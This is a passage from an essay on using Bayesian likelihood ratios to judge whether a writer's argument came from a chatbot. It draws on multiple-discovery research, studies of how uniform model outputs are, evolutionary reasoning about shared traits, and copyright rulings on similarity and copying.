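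However, the 3 percent risk covers only the last few months of a project. Clancy treats a risk of 2 to 3 percent as annual and calculates a 54 to 67 percent chance that, if one scientist dropped an idea, nobody else would publish it within 20 years. If the period in Hill and Stein's data is about four months, a 3 percent risk is nearly 9 percent a year, and the chance that nobody else would publish the idea within 20 years falls to 16 percent. Neither calculation is very reliable, since both depend on the risk staying constant for 20 years.

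### Words, citations and patents

Clancy collects several other attempts to count convergence across a whole field. Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for technical words new to evolutionary medicine, assuming that a new word usually marks an idea borrowed from another field. Of the 3,488 such words that stayed in use, 197 (5.6 percent) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is more realistic, because some of those papers had the same author.

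Bikard (2020) searched PubMed, a medical database of 29.3 million papers, for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite side by side, and found 10,927 pairs. Most of the papers were ineligible, because a pair could qualify only if both papers had at least five citations and enough of the articles citing them were available in full.

Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first. When two parties claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides this number by about 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02 percent, or 0.04 percent if both sides of each dispute count. These records omit inventors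 who gave up after finding a rival's patent.

Rejected applications point the other way. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million American patents and found that examiners had used about 14 percent of them to reject a later application as not new. Many of those rejections concerned only part of the later invention. Using separate data on how many applications fail completely, Clancy estimates that over a decade at most 8 percent of patents caused a later application to fail because the inventions were too similar. He hesitates to put much weight on this figure because some applicants may have copied the earlier patent and hoped that nobody would notice. The columnist's match with the chatbot has the same confound.

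| What researchers counted | What made two ideas the same | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' current projects, 1966 | The scientist's own judgement | One project | About 2.5% |
| Projects on protein structures | Proteins at least 50% similar | Usually 2 to 6 months | 5% |
| New words in evolutionary medicine | The same technical word | One year | 5.6%, perhaps 2 to 3% |
| Patents that blocked a later application | Overlap with at least one claim | About ten years | 14% |
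| Patents that sank a later application | Overlap with the whole invention | About ten years | At most 8% |
| Patent interferences | A formal dispute over one invention | While both claims were active | 0.02% |

These rates average over important and unimportant ideas, and important ideas attract more people. According to Clancy, the most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's related work had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In an earlier version of the scooping study, papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom found that the most cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody rediscovers it in 20 years is only 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the central ideas would survive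 the loss of any one discoverer, but that many minor ideas would be lost.

The bus column's frequency argument belongs to the trunk, so the low average rates for scientific papers say very little about it.

### What counts as the same idea

The rates in the table depend heavily on how similar two projects must be to count as the same idea. Hill and Stein treat two proteins as the same if their amino acid chains are at least 50 percent similar. They call this conservative, because other researchers have suggested that 30 percent is enough for one protein to serve as a model for another. A 30 percent cutoff would group more projects together, and requiring identical chains would group fewer. Even the race between Irvine and Leiden looks less like a match if the description includes the methods. Both teams found the same arrangement of the two proteins, but Irvine locked them together chemically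 before taking its images, while Leiden combined crystallography with magnetic measurements.

Multiple discoveries are easy to identify in structural biology because each protein has a structure to find and most researchers use the same technique. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where two papers on how the minimum wage affects employment can differ in their methods, settings and conclusions. Sharing a topic is not enough to make two such papers a multiple discovery.

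Under a Poisson model, the share of ideas with multiple independent authors depends heavily on how broadly each idea is described. For example, a broad idea, such as paying for free buses out of parking charges, might have ten equally likely versions, each proposed independently by an average of 0.1 people. If the versions count as separate ideas, about 5 percent of those that anyone proposes have two or more independent authors. Counting them all as one idea raises the average to 1 and that share to 42 percent, even though the proposals themselves are the same.

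A reader who compares a column with a chatbot's replies can describe the idea broadly or narrowly, but must use the same description for both rates. Suppose that 60 percent of the replies suggest paying for the buses from parking charges, and 4 percent of unaided writers do. The likelihood ratio is then 15, compared with the earlier 171 for the narrower proposal of auctioning kerbside permits. If the reader counts every reply that mentions parking charges, but only unaided writers who mention an auction, the result is 0.6 ÷ 0.00175, or 343, which is not the correct ratio for either proposal. This mistake is easy to make because a vague reply looks like the specific proposal to someone who has just read it in the column.

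The narrower description is usually better when the column supports it, because it discards less information. But fewer old essays will match it, which makes it harder to measure how often people reach the idea unaided.

### Shared news

The independence of the discoveries in these records is often doubtful. Newton and Leibniz exchanged information about their methods in the 1670s, and their followers later fought over whether Leibniz had borrowed his calculus from Newton. Darwin and Wallace had corresponded before Wallace sent Darwin his theory. Hill and Stein have better grounds for assuming independence, because crystallographers are unusually secretive. In their survey, 80 percent of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate their findings before a journal publishes them.

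Research topics can diverge when scientists have less access to each other's work. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) of scientists on opposite sides in the First World War. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85 percent. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike with each year of the war. If both sides had been working through the same list of inevitable discoveries, their topics should have stayed similar.

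Borjas and Doran (2012) describe whole areas of mathematics that Soviet mathematicians developed during the Cold War and Americans largely did not. They quote the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might have known how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

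Much of the convergence in the historical record probably depends on people reading the same things at about the same time. This fits Merton's view that discoveries become nearly inevitable only once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

Shared news makes it harder to establish that two scientists made a discovery separately. It matters less when attributing an idea to a language model, because the unaided rate (how often people reach the idea without the model) includes ideas that people get from each other. Studies of multiple discovery try to exclude such borrowing, and to the extent that they succeed, their rates are too low for this purpose. Newspaper columnists also follow the same daily news, which is another reason to expect more convergence among them than between two secretive laboratories.

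### From a group's rate to one person's chance

Most of these studies measure how often somebody else reaches an idea. To evaluate a match, the reader needs to know the probability that this columnist would have reached the idea without a model, given that she was writing about this problem at this time.

The chance of an independent match can be much higher when two teams are known to be working on the same problem. Only 5 percent of projects in structural biology end in a race, mainly because few teams are finishing work on the same protein at the same time. Two competent teams that choose the same protein will usually get the same structure. An accuser who knew that Leiden had been working on P450cam and its partner would greatly underestimate the chance of an independent match with Irvine by putting it at 5 percent.

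Suppose that proposals about buses are about as contested as protein structures, so that somebody else will independently publish any given proposal within a year with a probability of 9 percent. Suppose also that 50 writers each publish one column on bus fares that year, that the columnist is one of them, and that each is equally likely to be the person who proposes the parking auction. If p is the chance for one writer, then the chance that none of the 50 proposes it is

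(1 − p)^50 = 0.91

This gives p = 0.0019, or about one writer in 530. With the 30 percent model rate and 10 percent prior used earlier, the likelihood ratio is about 160 and the probability that the idea came from the model is 95 percent.

The probability depends on which group of writers the reader considers. If he uses the 9 percent itself, which covers all 50 writers although he is accusing only one, the probability drops to 27 percent. If he instead divides the 9 percent among 2,000 columnists, most of whom never write about buses, it rises to 99.9 percent. That is too high, because he already knows that she wrote about fares.

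The chance that a writer proposes the auction unaided also depends on when they write. Suppose the city publishes a report on parking in March, and ten of the 50 columns appear the following month. If two-thirds of the year's risk falls in that month, measured on a logarithmic scale so that risks add up, each writer that month has a 0.63 percent chance of proposing the auction unaided. Or suppose there is no report, but five of the 50 writers specialise in parking and together account for half of the risk.

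| Whose chance the reader uses | Unaided rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of model origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone among the 50 writers on fares | 9% | 3.3 | 27% |
| One of 2,000 columnists on any subject | 0.0047% | 6,400 | 99.9% |
| One of the 50 writers on fares | 0.19% | 160 | 95% |
| A writer on fares in the month after the report | 0.63% | 48 | 84% |
| A writer on fares who specialises in parking | 0.94% | 32 | 78% |
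| A writer on fares who does not | 0.10% | 290 | 97% |

The table uses a prior of 10 percent in every row, although a parking specialist may also have less reason to ask a chatbot. The columnist's earlier articles would show whether she is a parking specialist. Reading a dozen of them would probably improve the estimate more than a better figure for the rate of multiple discovery in science.

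## Why typical model conclusions say little about origin

Language models learn from human text, so the arguments they give most often tend to be common among people too. A columnist who opposes free buses out of concern for service frequency could therefore have picked up that objection almost anywhere.

This reasoning holds for the bus column but not for everything a model often says, because models favour some answers that hardly any person would give.

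### The upper limit on the likelihood ratio

The numerator of the likelihood ratio is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, however often the model repeats itself. It follows that

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / unaided rate

If half of all unaided writers make an argument, finding it in a column can at most double the odds that it came from a model. The limit rises as the idea gets rarer:

| Unaided rate | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest probability of model origin, from a 10% prior |
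|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 20% | 5 | 36% |
| 5% | 20 | 69% |
| 1% | 100 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99% |

With an unaided rate of 20 percent, the frequency argument can raise the reader's estimate to at most 36 percent. He had already reached 33 percent, so there is little point in asking the chatbot again.

The limit on the likelihood ratio depends only on how often unaided writers make the argument, which the reader can estimate without using a chatbot. He needs only a lower bound on that rate, which takes far fewer essays from before chatbots existed than an upper bound would. If he finds the argument in 60 of 300 such essays, the unaided rate is almost certainly above 14 percent, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 7, however often the model makes the argument.

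### When a model exaggerates human preferences

Common ideas have low limits, but whether a model's most typical answers are the least informative about origin depends on how the model's rates relate to the human rates.

If the model gives each answer exactly as often as people do, every answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a rare answer is no evidence of whether an idea came from the model or a person.

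Now suppose that the model exaggerates, so that its rate for each answer is proportional to the human rate raised to some power above 1. Take a question with three possible answers, which people give with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a power of 3. The cubes add up to 0.244, and dividing each cube by that total gives the model's shares:

| Human share | Cubed | Model share | Likelihood ratio | Probability of model origin, from a 10% prior |
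|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.89 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.11 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.5% |

Only the most common answer is evidence that a person got it from the model, and that evidence is weak, at less than 2 decibans. The rarest answer is much stronger evidence in the opposite direction, at about 14 decibans, so a person who gives it very probably did not get it from this model.

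A higher power would not help the accuser much. As the power grows, the model gives the most common answer nearly every time, and the likelihood ratio for that answer approaches its upper limit of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. Exaggeration also shrinks the share of any answer that people give less often than an even split would imply. With three answers, an even split is a third each, so the model gives both of the less popular answers less often than people do.

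The choice of a "random" number is a real example. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites a survey in which Kubovy and Psotka asked passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across this survey and three earlier studies, 28.4 percent of 1,770 people chose 7. Ansari also calculated the exact probability that open-weight models, which anyone can download, give to each number from 1 to 10. Among models with instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, 7 was the most likely answer in 28 of 33 test conditions. A person's answer of 7 is still weak evidence that the number came from a model. Even if a model said 7 every time, the likelihood ratio would be only 3.5, which would raise a 10 percent prior to 28 percent. An answer of 1 would be much stronger evidence against a model origin, because the tuned models almost never choose either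 end of the range.

Ansari also compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, and in all 15 the tuned version spread its choices less evenly. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), Jang and colleagues found that models collapse further onto a single answer at every stage of this later training. One suspected cause is the preferences of the people who rate replies for training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that these raters tend to prefer replies that were already more probable under the untuned model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A model that learns from such ratings will give more conventional answers.

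The same paper reports that some models err in the opposite direction and give more varied answers than the data they are supposed to match. If a power of 0.5 represents such a model, the three answers would have shares of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 and likelihood ratios of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9, so the rarest answer would now point most strongly towards the model. A reader therefore has to sample the model in question, because general claims that models are predictable don't settle whether a match is evidence for or against the model being the source.

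### Favourites that people do not share

Raising human answer rates to a power never changes their order, so under this kind of exaggeration the model's most common answer is always the most common human answer too. Real models don't always follow the human order.

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 20,000 stories, using prompts as plain as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 percent of them and a character called Elias in 26.5 percent. The name Elias was 900 times as common in these stories as in 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021. Amateur fiction on Reddit resembled the novels.

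The models also changed the ranking of characters and names. Novelists mention bakers and mayors about three or four times as often as keepers, but a keeper appears in 48.1 percent of the models' stories and a baker or a mayor in only a few percent. Novelists use the name Mara more than Elias, while the models use Elias more.

Counts of words are not yet a likelihood ratio, which needs the share of *stories* that contain the name. The models' stories average 640 words. At the novelists' rate of 2.7 uses per million words, a passage of that length contains 0.0017 uses of "Elias" on average, so at most 0.17 percent of such passages mention one. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 0.265 ÷ 0.0017, or about 150. If novelists who use the name repeat it as often as the models do, about six times per story, the ratio is roughly 900. From a 10 percent prior, that gives a probability of model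 origin between 94 and 99 percent for a short story about someone called Elias. (This assumes that the writer gave the model a prompt as bare as the ones in the experiment, and that passages from novels are a fair stand-in for short stories.)

"Elias" is as typical of these models as 7 is of the number-choosers, and models give it less often than they give many other typical answers. It is still much stronger evidence of model origin than 7, because a writer naming a character has thousands of names to choose from and human choices are spread thinly across them. With only ten numbers to choose from, at least one must have a human share of 10 percent or more, and the likelihood ratio for that number cannot exceed 10.

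The origin of such favourites is unclear. Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of one of the four models, OLMo 3, and found that the name is rare there too. Only about 4 percent of the stories in its later training contained any of the 11 words that dominate the generated stories. They suspect that this later training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving a small set of inoffensive characters such as lighthouse keepers, but they have not tested this. Whatever the cause, the finding weakens the premise that a model's most common output must be common among people.

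Some of the names that models favour hardly existed before models produced them. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) cites an investigation of the name Elara Voss, which had no presence before language models and now appears in more than 62 books on Amazon. If the author of one of these books got the name from a model, a novelist who picks it up from that book also gets it from a model, indirectly.

An answer is typical if a model gives it often, whether or not people do. It is overproduced if the model gives it much more often than unaided people do. The likelihood ratio measures overproduction, and typicality is only one of its two inputs. The original claim therefore needs a qualification. A typical conclusion is weak evidence of model origin when people often reach it unaided, but it can be very strong evidence when they rarely do. A conclusion the model rarely gives can be stronger evidence against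 model origin than a typical one is for it.

### How much models repeat themselves and each other

Most research on the sameness of model output measures typicality. The best-known example, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models. It converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79 percent of the requests, the responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models was nearly as high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

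These scores are hard to interpret on their own. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of responses to *different* requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible replies to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. Among replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity, but a high score does not establish that two texts contain the same idea.

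Sorting replies by idea is more useful for attribution. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 replies, and in 90.2 percent of the replies that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. These rates don't show that a poet who writes "time is a river" got the line from a model, because the comparison goes back to Heraclitus and neither study measured how often people make it. Using the 80.5 percent rate, the likelihood ratio would be 1.6 if half of all people asked chose a river, and 40 if one in fifty did.

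That human figure is getting harder to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot in which they paid people online to write responses, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and left the results out. Using such responses to estimate how often people reach a conclusion unaided will make the rate too high for conclusions typical of models, and the likelihood ratio too low.

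Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did have a human group. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven different developers, then measured the average distance between one participant's answers and another's. (Distance here is 1 minus the similarity, so a larger number means more varied answers.)

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
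|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| A chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Some of the online participants may have used chatbots, which would make the human answers look too much alike. Wenger and Kenett repeated the comparison with answers that other researchers had collected in person, before language models were in wide use, and found a similar spread. Models also tend to write in similar formats, but the gap remained when they included only one-word answers (0.708 for models and 0.850 for people).

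The seven models date from 2024, but newer models are no more varied on the first of these tests. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave that test to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 among the earliest to below 0.40 among the latest.

If models' answers cluster where people's answers spread out, the models must give some answers more often than people do. But an average distance doesn't show which answers those are or how much more often models give them, so none of these figures can be used directly in Bayes' rule.

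### Measured rates for research ideas

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, July 2026) does give both rates for the same kinds of idea. The researchers started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired it, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works, and asked for a new research idea. They then had a model classify the human and machine ideas by why the work was worth doing and how it would proceed. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 150 papers and mostly agreed with them.

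The models had a strong tendency to connect things. The justification for a project was often that two lines of research had not yet been brought together, and the proposed method was often a combination of existing ones. The researchers also analyzed the ideas from two of the models by reducing each idea to its main verb.

| Feature of the idea | Human papers | Models | Likelihood ratio | Probability of model origin, from a 10% prior |
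|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive: connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1 to 64.2% | 3.9 to 5.3 | 30 to 37% |
| Method: synthesis of existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5 to 38.7% | 4.4 to 7.6 | 33 to 46% |
| Main verb: integrate | 2.35% | 34.2% | 14.6 | 62% |
| Main verb: replace | 9.13% | 0.92% | 0.1 | 1% |

Exaggeration of human preferences cannot explain the first row. The researchers sorted motives into seven categories, so an even split would put 14.3 percent in each. The connecting motive's human share is lower, at 12.1 percent. Exaggerating the human shares by raising them to a power would have made it rarer still, yet the models use it four to five times as often as people do. The models overproduce it in the same way as the lighthouses, though far less extremely.

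Even so, none of these features comes close to the ratio of 171 that a reader with a 10 percent prior needs for 95 percent confidence. Multiplying the ratios in the first three rows would give a large enough number, but this would be a mistake because they mostly describe the same habit. An idea meant to connect two literatures will usually involve synthesis, and its main verb may well be "integrate". The last row is about as informative as the third, but it is evidence of human origin, since people propose replacing one faulty component of a method ten times as often as these models do.

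The ratios are rough. The human ideas had survived experiments and peer review, whereas the models produced theirs in one attempt. Some of the papers also appeared as late as 2026, and the researchers may have used models themselves, which would make the human and model rates more similar than if the researchers had worked unaided. The model rate also depends on settings. In one small Qwen model, switching on extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it replies, raised the share of connecting motives from 49.7 to 71.1 percent.

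### Why a match cannot identify the model

Suppose the columnist's parking auction appears in 30 percent of ChatGPT's replies and 27 percent of those from Anthropic's Claude. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so her column provides almost no evidence about which of the two she used. A reader who still believes it was ChatGPT is relying on his prior that more people use ChatGPT.

Models from different developers agree because they are trained in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web text, the same basic task of predicting the next word, and similar methods of later training. Models from the same family are only slightly more alike than models from unrelated developers. On the test of unusual uses, Wenger and Kenett found an average distance of 0.441 among five of Meta's Llama models, compared with 0.445 among models from unrelated developers. In the research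 study, ideas from Qwen and DeepSeek models about the same set of papers were more similar to each other (0.83) than either was to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78).

Most of what distinguishes one model from another is lost when someone retells its ideas. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 features of their replies. A score of 1 means that two different models are as alike as two replies from the same model, and 0 means that they are as unlike as a random pair of replies. Overall meaning scored 0.905. The phrases that open and close a reply scored 0.115 and 0.101, which makes them a good guide to which model wrote a text. A columnist who restates an argument in her own words keeps its meaning but drops those phrases.

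Detailed content may preserve slightly more evidence of origin. Qiu and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, models grew closer in overall meaning but about 10 percent further apart when compared sentence by sentence. Models also disagree on some subjects. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models about preferences for flights, restaurants and products, and found little consensus even on the most probable answers. In Ansari's tests with ranges above 10, no number was the favourite in more than 42 percent of the conditions.

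Disagreement between models makes it easier to identify a particular model but harder to show that any model was involved. Google's gemma-3-4b picked 17 with a probability that rounds to 1 when it had to choose a number from 1 to 30 and Ansari had supplied the start of its reply. If a tenth of the people who consult a model use that one, and the other models never say 17, the model rate for someone whose chatbot is unknown is only 0.1. If every model favoured 17, the rate would be close to 1 and the likelihood ratio about ten times as high, but a match would not help identify which model was used.

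For the same reason, a reader who gets the parking auction from five different chatbots has a better estimate of how often models suggest it, not five independent pieces of evidence that the columnist used a chatbot. The strength of his evidence still depends on how that rate compares with how often people think of the idea unaided.

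## How distinctive an argument has to be

So far the reader has compared only the bus column's main argument with the chatbot's replies. The column also has a conclusion, premises, an order for those premises, examples, perhaps a coined term, and points the writer left out. People arrive at some of these features independently far more often than others.

### Forced and arbitrary features

A feature of an argument is forced if the facts or the logic of the problem leave a competent writer little choice about it, and arbitrary if she could have picked any of many alternatives without weakening the argument.

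| Feature | Mostly forced | Mostly arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Spend the money on frequent service | Auction kerbside parking permits to pay for free buses |
| Premise | The fare revenue in the city's budget | An hour at a bus stop costs a rider half her hourly wage |
| Order | A problem, then its remedy | Schools, then hospitals, then shops |
| Example | Tallinn, which made transport free for residents in 2013 | A hospital cleaner whose shift ends at 11.40 pm |
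| Term | "Free buses" | "Waiting tax" |
| Omission | The history of trams | The money saved by no longer collecting fares |

Anyone who looks up the city's fare revenue finds the same figure, so its appearance in the column is almost no evidence that the columnist used a chatbot. A shared order of points can also be weak evidence. Four points can go in 24 orders, but a problem, a remedy, an objection to the remedy and an answer to the objection make sense in only one, so a match in their order doesn't justify a likelihood ratio near 24.

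Every column omits most of the points it could make, so an omission is evidence only if most unaided writers would have included the point. If 70 percent of them mention the savings from not collecting fares, omitting those savings has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

Local facts can make a seemingly arbitrary detail an obvious choice. If a city has just cancelled the late bus to its hospital, a hospital cleaner is an obvious example to use in a column about buses. Biologists face a similar problem with traits that two lineages share. The National Humanities Center's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin* (2010) explains that, on Darwin's view, they must judge whether natural selection favoured a trait in both lineages before they can tell how strongly it supports common ancestry. A reader who knows little about buses or the city will find it hard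 to judge whether local facts would have led separate columnists to the same detail.

### Darwin's principle and its exceptions

The distinction between forced and arbitrary features follows Darwin's remark that adaptive characters are "almost valueless to the systematist". But Sober and Steel point out that he also treated one useful trait as good evidence of common ancestry, namely the framework of bones shared by the human hand, the bat's wing, the porpoise's fin and the horse's leg.

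Darwin's wording suggests that the bones count as evidence of common ancestry because these animals use them differently, but that would not explain why the shared genetic code counts too. Sober and Steel instead distinguish two kinds of selection. Directional selection pushes lineages towards a trait wherever they started, so unrelated species can converge on it. Under this kind of selection, harmful similarities are the strongest evidence of common ancestry, followed by neutral ones and then adaptive ones. (In an argument, the counterpart of a harmful trait is an error.) Stabilising selection keeps a lineage where it is, and an adaptive similarity that it preserves is stronger evidence than a neutral one.

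The difference can be large. In the earlier example, the ratio for a trait found in 1 percent of species started at about 100 and fell to 11 as the lineages changed. If stabilising selection halves the rate of change, the ratio falls only to about 32.

Different writers can arrive at the frequency argument independently because it is useful. A term such as "waiting tax" can persist for another reason: once a writer has built her column around it, she cannot replace it without rewriting the rest. Whether a feature is useful therefore matters less for attribution than whether unaided writers converge on it and whether it survives retelling.

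An arbitrary detail is much stronger evidence of a shared source when more people use it. When the ratio is 11 for two species, Sober and Steel's formulas give a ratio between about 340 and 1,090 for three, depending on how closely the three are related. Three columnists who all write about a "waiting tax" very probably have a common source, though it may be a recent podcast rather than a language model.

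Sober and Steel prove that a shared trait always favours common ancestry, at least slightly, if five assumptions hold:

- A species is as likely to have the trait under one hypothesis as under the other.
- Once we know the ancestor's trait, one descendant's trait tells us nothing more about the other's.
- None of the probabilities is 0 or 1.
- If the species have separate ancestors, those ancestors' traits are independent.
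- A change in the ancestor that makes the trait more likely in one descendant also makes it more likely in the other.

The first assumption often fails for chatbots. In the earlier example, people called for the transport minister's resignation more often than the model did.

The last assumption can fail too. Suppose two columnists both propose half-price fares. One tones down radical proposals, so she would turn free buses into half fares but leave full fares alone. The other makes cautious proposals bolder, so he would turn full fares into half fares but leave free buses alone. If both started from the same policy paper, they would agree on half fares only if the paper had proposed them. The numbers Sober and Steel give for an imaginary trait fit this case. Suppose 49 percent of policy papers propose free buses, 49 percent full fares and 2 percent half fares. The chance that both columnists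 arrive at half fares is then 2 percent if they read the same paper and about 26 percent if they read two unrelated ones, so their agreement is about 13 times as probable without a common source.

### Combining features

Likelihood ratios multiply when features are independent, which means that a writer who has one feature is neither more nor less likely to have another. This must be true both among columns that came from a model and among those that did not. Suppose that the column and the chatbot's replies share four features, with these invented rates:

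| Matching feature | Columns with model origin | Columns without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion: spend the money on frequent service | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Premise: waiting costs riders more than the fare | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Term: "waiting tax" | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| Example: a hospital cleaner on a late shift | 30% | 10% | 3 |

If the four features are independent, the combined ratio is 4.5 × 6 × 15 × 3 = 1,215, about seven times the 171 that a reader with a 10 percent prior needs for 95 percent confidence. For that reader, it raises the probability that the argument came from the model to 99.3 percent.

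But the features are not independent. Suppose that every writer who uses "waiting tax" argues that waiting costs riders more than the fare, and concludes that the city should run more buses. The premise and the conclusion then add no evidence beyond the term, so only the term and the example contribute to the ratio. It is 15 × 3 = 45 instead of 171, and the probability of model origin is 83 percent.

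If the four features were independent, three or four of 90,000 essays that did not come from a model would have all of them. In fact, 1,800 use the term, and all of those also have the premise and conclusion. A tenth of them, 180 essays, also mention a hospital cleaner. Assuming independence therefore makes an unaided match look fifty times rarer than it is.

Usually one feature makes another more likely without guaranteeing it. The general rule for two features is

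likelihood ratio of A and B = likelihood ratio of A × likelihood ratio of B among columns that have A

For example, writers who think about waiting may also think about shift workers. If 25 percent of the unaided writers who use "waiting tax" choose a hospital cleaner, and the rate among the model's columns is still 30 percent, the choice of a cleaner contributes a ratio of only 1.2. The combined ratio is then 18, and the probability of model origin is 67 percent.

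Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. If the model's "waiting tax" always comes with a hospital cleaner, while unaided writers combine the two only by chance, the pair appears in 30 percent of columns from the model and 0.2 percent of the others. The ratio is then 150, more than three times the product of the separate ratios.

To reach 171, the reader needs two unrelated details with ratios of about 13 each, three with ratios of 5.6, or four with ratios of 3.6. No single detail has to be extraordinary, but each must add something the others don't already imply.

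### How courts infer copying from similarity

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so a columnist does not infringe it by putting a chatbot's argument in her own words. But since at least the 1880s, American judges have been deciding whether similarities between works came from copying, and much of their reasoning also applies to ideas.

Independent creation is a complete defence to copyright infringement. The legal scholar Buccafusco explains that, in American law, an author can get a valid copyright only in what she created independently, and a later work infringes only if at least part of it is a copy. Posner (1997) defends the rule in *Ty, Inc. v. GMA Accessories, Inc.* on the practical ground that a composer cannot check a new song against every copyrighted work, especially since unpublished works have copyright too.

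Copyright claimants rarely have direct evidence of copying. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lets them prove it by showing that the works are similar and that the defendant had access to the earlier one, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see it. A bare possibility of access is not enough. Courts have had more trouble with claimants who have little or no evidence of access and rely on the similarity itself.

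Ronald Selle claimed that the Bee Gees had copied "How Deep Is Your Love" from his song "Let It End". He had played his song in public two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies, eight of which returned it. Arrand Parsons, a music professor, testified that 24 of the 34 notes in the first eight bars of Selle's song matched the Bee Gees' notes in pitch and position. He thought nobody could have written the two songs independently. The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and Cudahy (1984) upheld the judge's decision on appeal in *Selle v. Gibb*.

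Cudahy required some evidence of a reasonable possibility that the Bee Gees had heard the song. He also held that, to prove copying from striking similarity, Selle had to rule out coincidence, independent creation and a common source. The number of matching notes was not enough to do this, because popular songs are short and tend to repeat a basic theme, so how unusual or intricate the matching passages were mattered more. Parsons had never compared two popular songs before this case, and he did not compare these two with any others, so he had no estimate of how often such a match would arise without copying. The Bee Gees' side had prepared a tape that set passages from both songs beside Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a Lennon and McCartney song and earlier songs by Barry Gibb, and Cudahy heard at least superficial similarities among them.

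Maurice Gibb of the Bee Gees mistook part of Selle's song for the band's own. Cronin comments that this confirms the obvious similarity of the melodies but doesn't show whether the band had access to Selle's song.

Selle's lawyer suggested that a claimant with less evidence of access must show greater similarity. Cudahy found no authority for this requirement but thought it appropriate, and it follows from Bayes' rule if evidence of access sets the prior. Suppose that one in a thousand independently written ballads would resemble Selle's song as closely as the Bee Gees' song did, and that a copy certainly would. The likelihood ratio is 1,000. If the prior probability that the Bee Gees heard the song and copied it was one in 10,000, the similarity raises it to only about 9 percent.

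In *Ty v. GMA Accessories*, Ty, the maker of Beanie Babies, accused GMA of copying its bean-bag pig and cow. Judge Posner held that similarity alone can be evidence of access if the later work closely resembles the earlier one and does not resemble anything in the public domain. The defendant can still rebut the inference by showing that it had no access or created the work independently.

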